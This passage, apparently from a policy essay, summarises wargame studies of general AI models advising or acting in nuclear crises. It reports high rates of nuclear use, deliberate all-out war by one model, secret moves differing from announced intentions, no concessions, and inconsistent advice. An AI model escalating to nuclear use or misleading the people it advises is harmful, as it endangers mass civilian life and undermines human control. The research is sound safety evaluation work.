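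In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) call China's agreement with the United States a valuable first step, and judge that AI for nuclear operations is now "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. But the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, helping it to interpret large amounts of data. The two accounts are compatible, because AI can shape warnings long before anyone considers letting it launch a missile.

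### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have begun to test how general AI models advise or act in nuclear crises. Lowther and McGiffin want narrow programs instead, so the tests are mainly relevant to what might happen if leaders or their staff consulted a general model.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

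| Model | Games in which it used battlefield nuclear weapons or went further | Games that reached all-out nuclear war through its moves |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne's simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and these replacements caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. No model made a concession, even when losing.

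GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in all of the games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed. Officials in an override window also face a deadline, but a launch follows if they run out of time, whereas the model in these games faced defeat.

In the games, the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time after nuclear threats or attacks, which suggests that threats are unreliable. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one, so the opponent could not tell it from a deliberate attack. Two automated systems would have the same difficulty.

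Payne also concludes that mutual credibility sped up conflict, which would count against making retaliation more certain. The evidence for this is weak. When Claude played against itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and the game turned nuclear on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. But when GPT-5.2 played against itself, it also found its opponent credible, and that game lasted 40 turns. The game with the lowest credibility, Gemini against itself, turned nuclear on the first turn.

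Jensen and colleagues found that models favored nuclear weapons much less when asked single questions than they did in Payne's games. They gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios, in many versions, with five possible answers from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of answers were nuclear, and most of those were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model. The format may explain the difference, since a single question gives a crisis no time to build up.

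The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, shuffling the order of the answers, and a model gave the same answer every time on only 43% of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state they were advising was North Korea. Three of them chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option.

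A briefing in an override window would probably contain both of those things. Two officials who asked the same model the same question might also get different advice, and neither would know unless they compared answers. Payne recommends testing models with and without time pressure, and a government that lets officials consult a model during a countdown would need to test it under time pressure.
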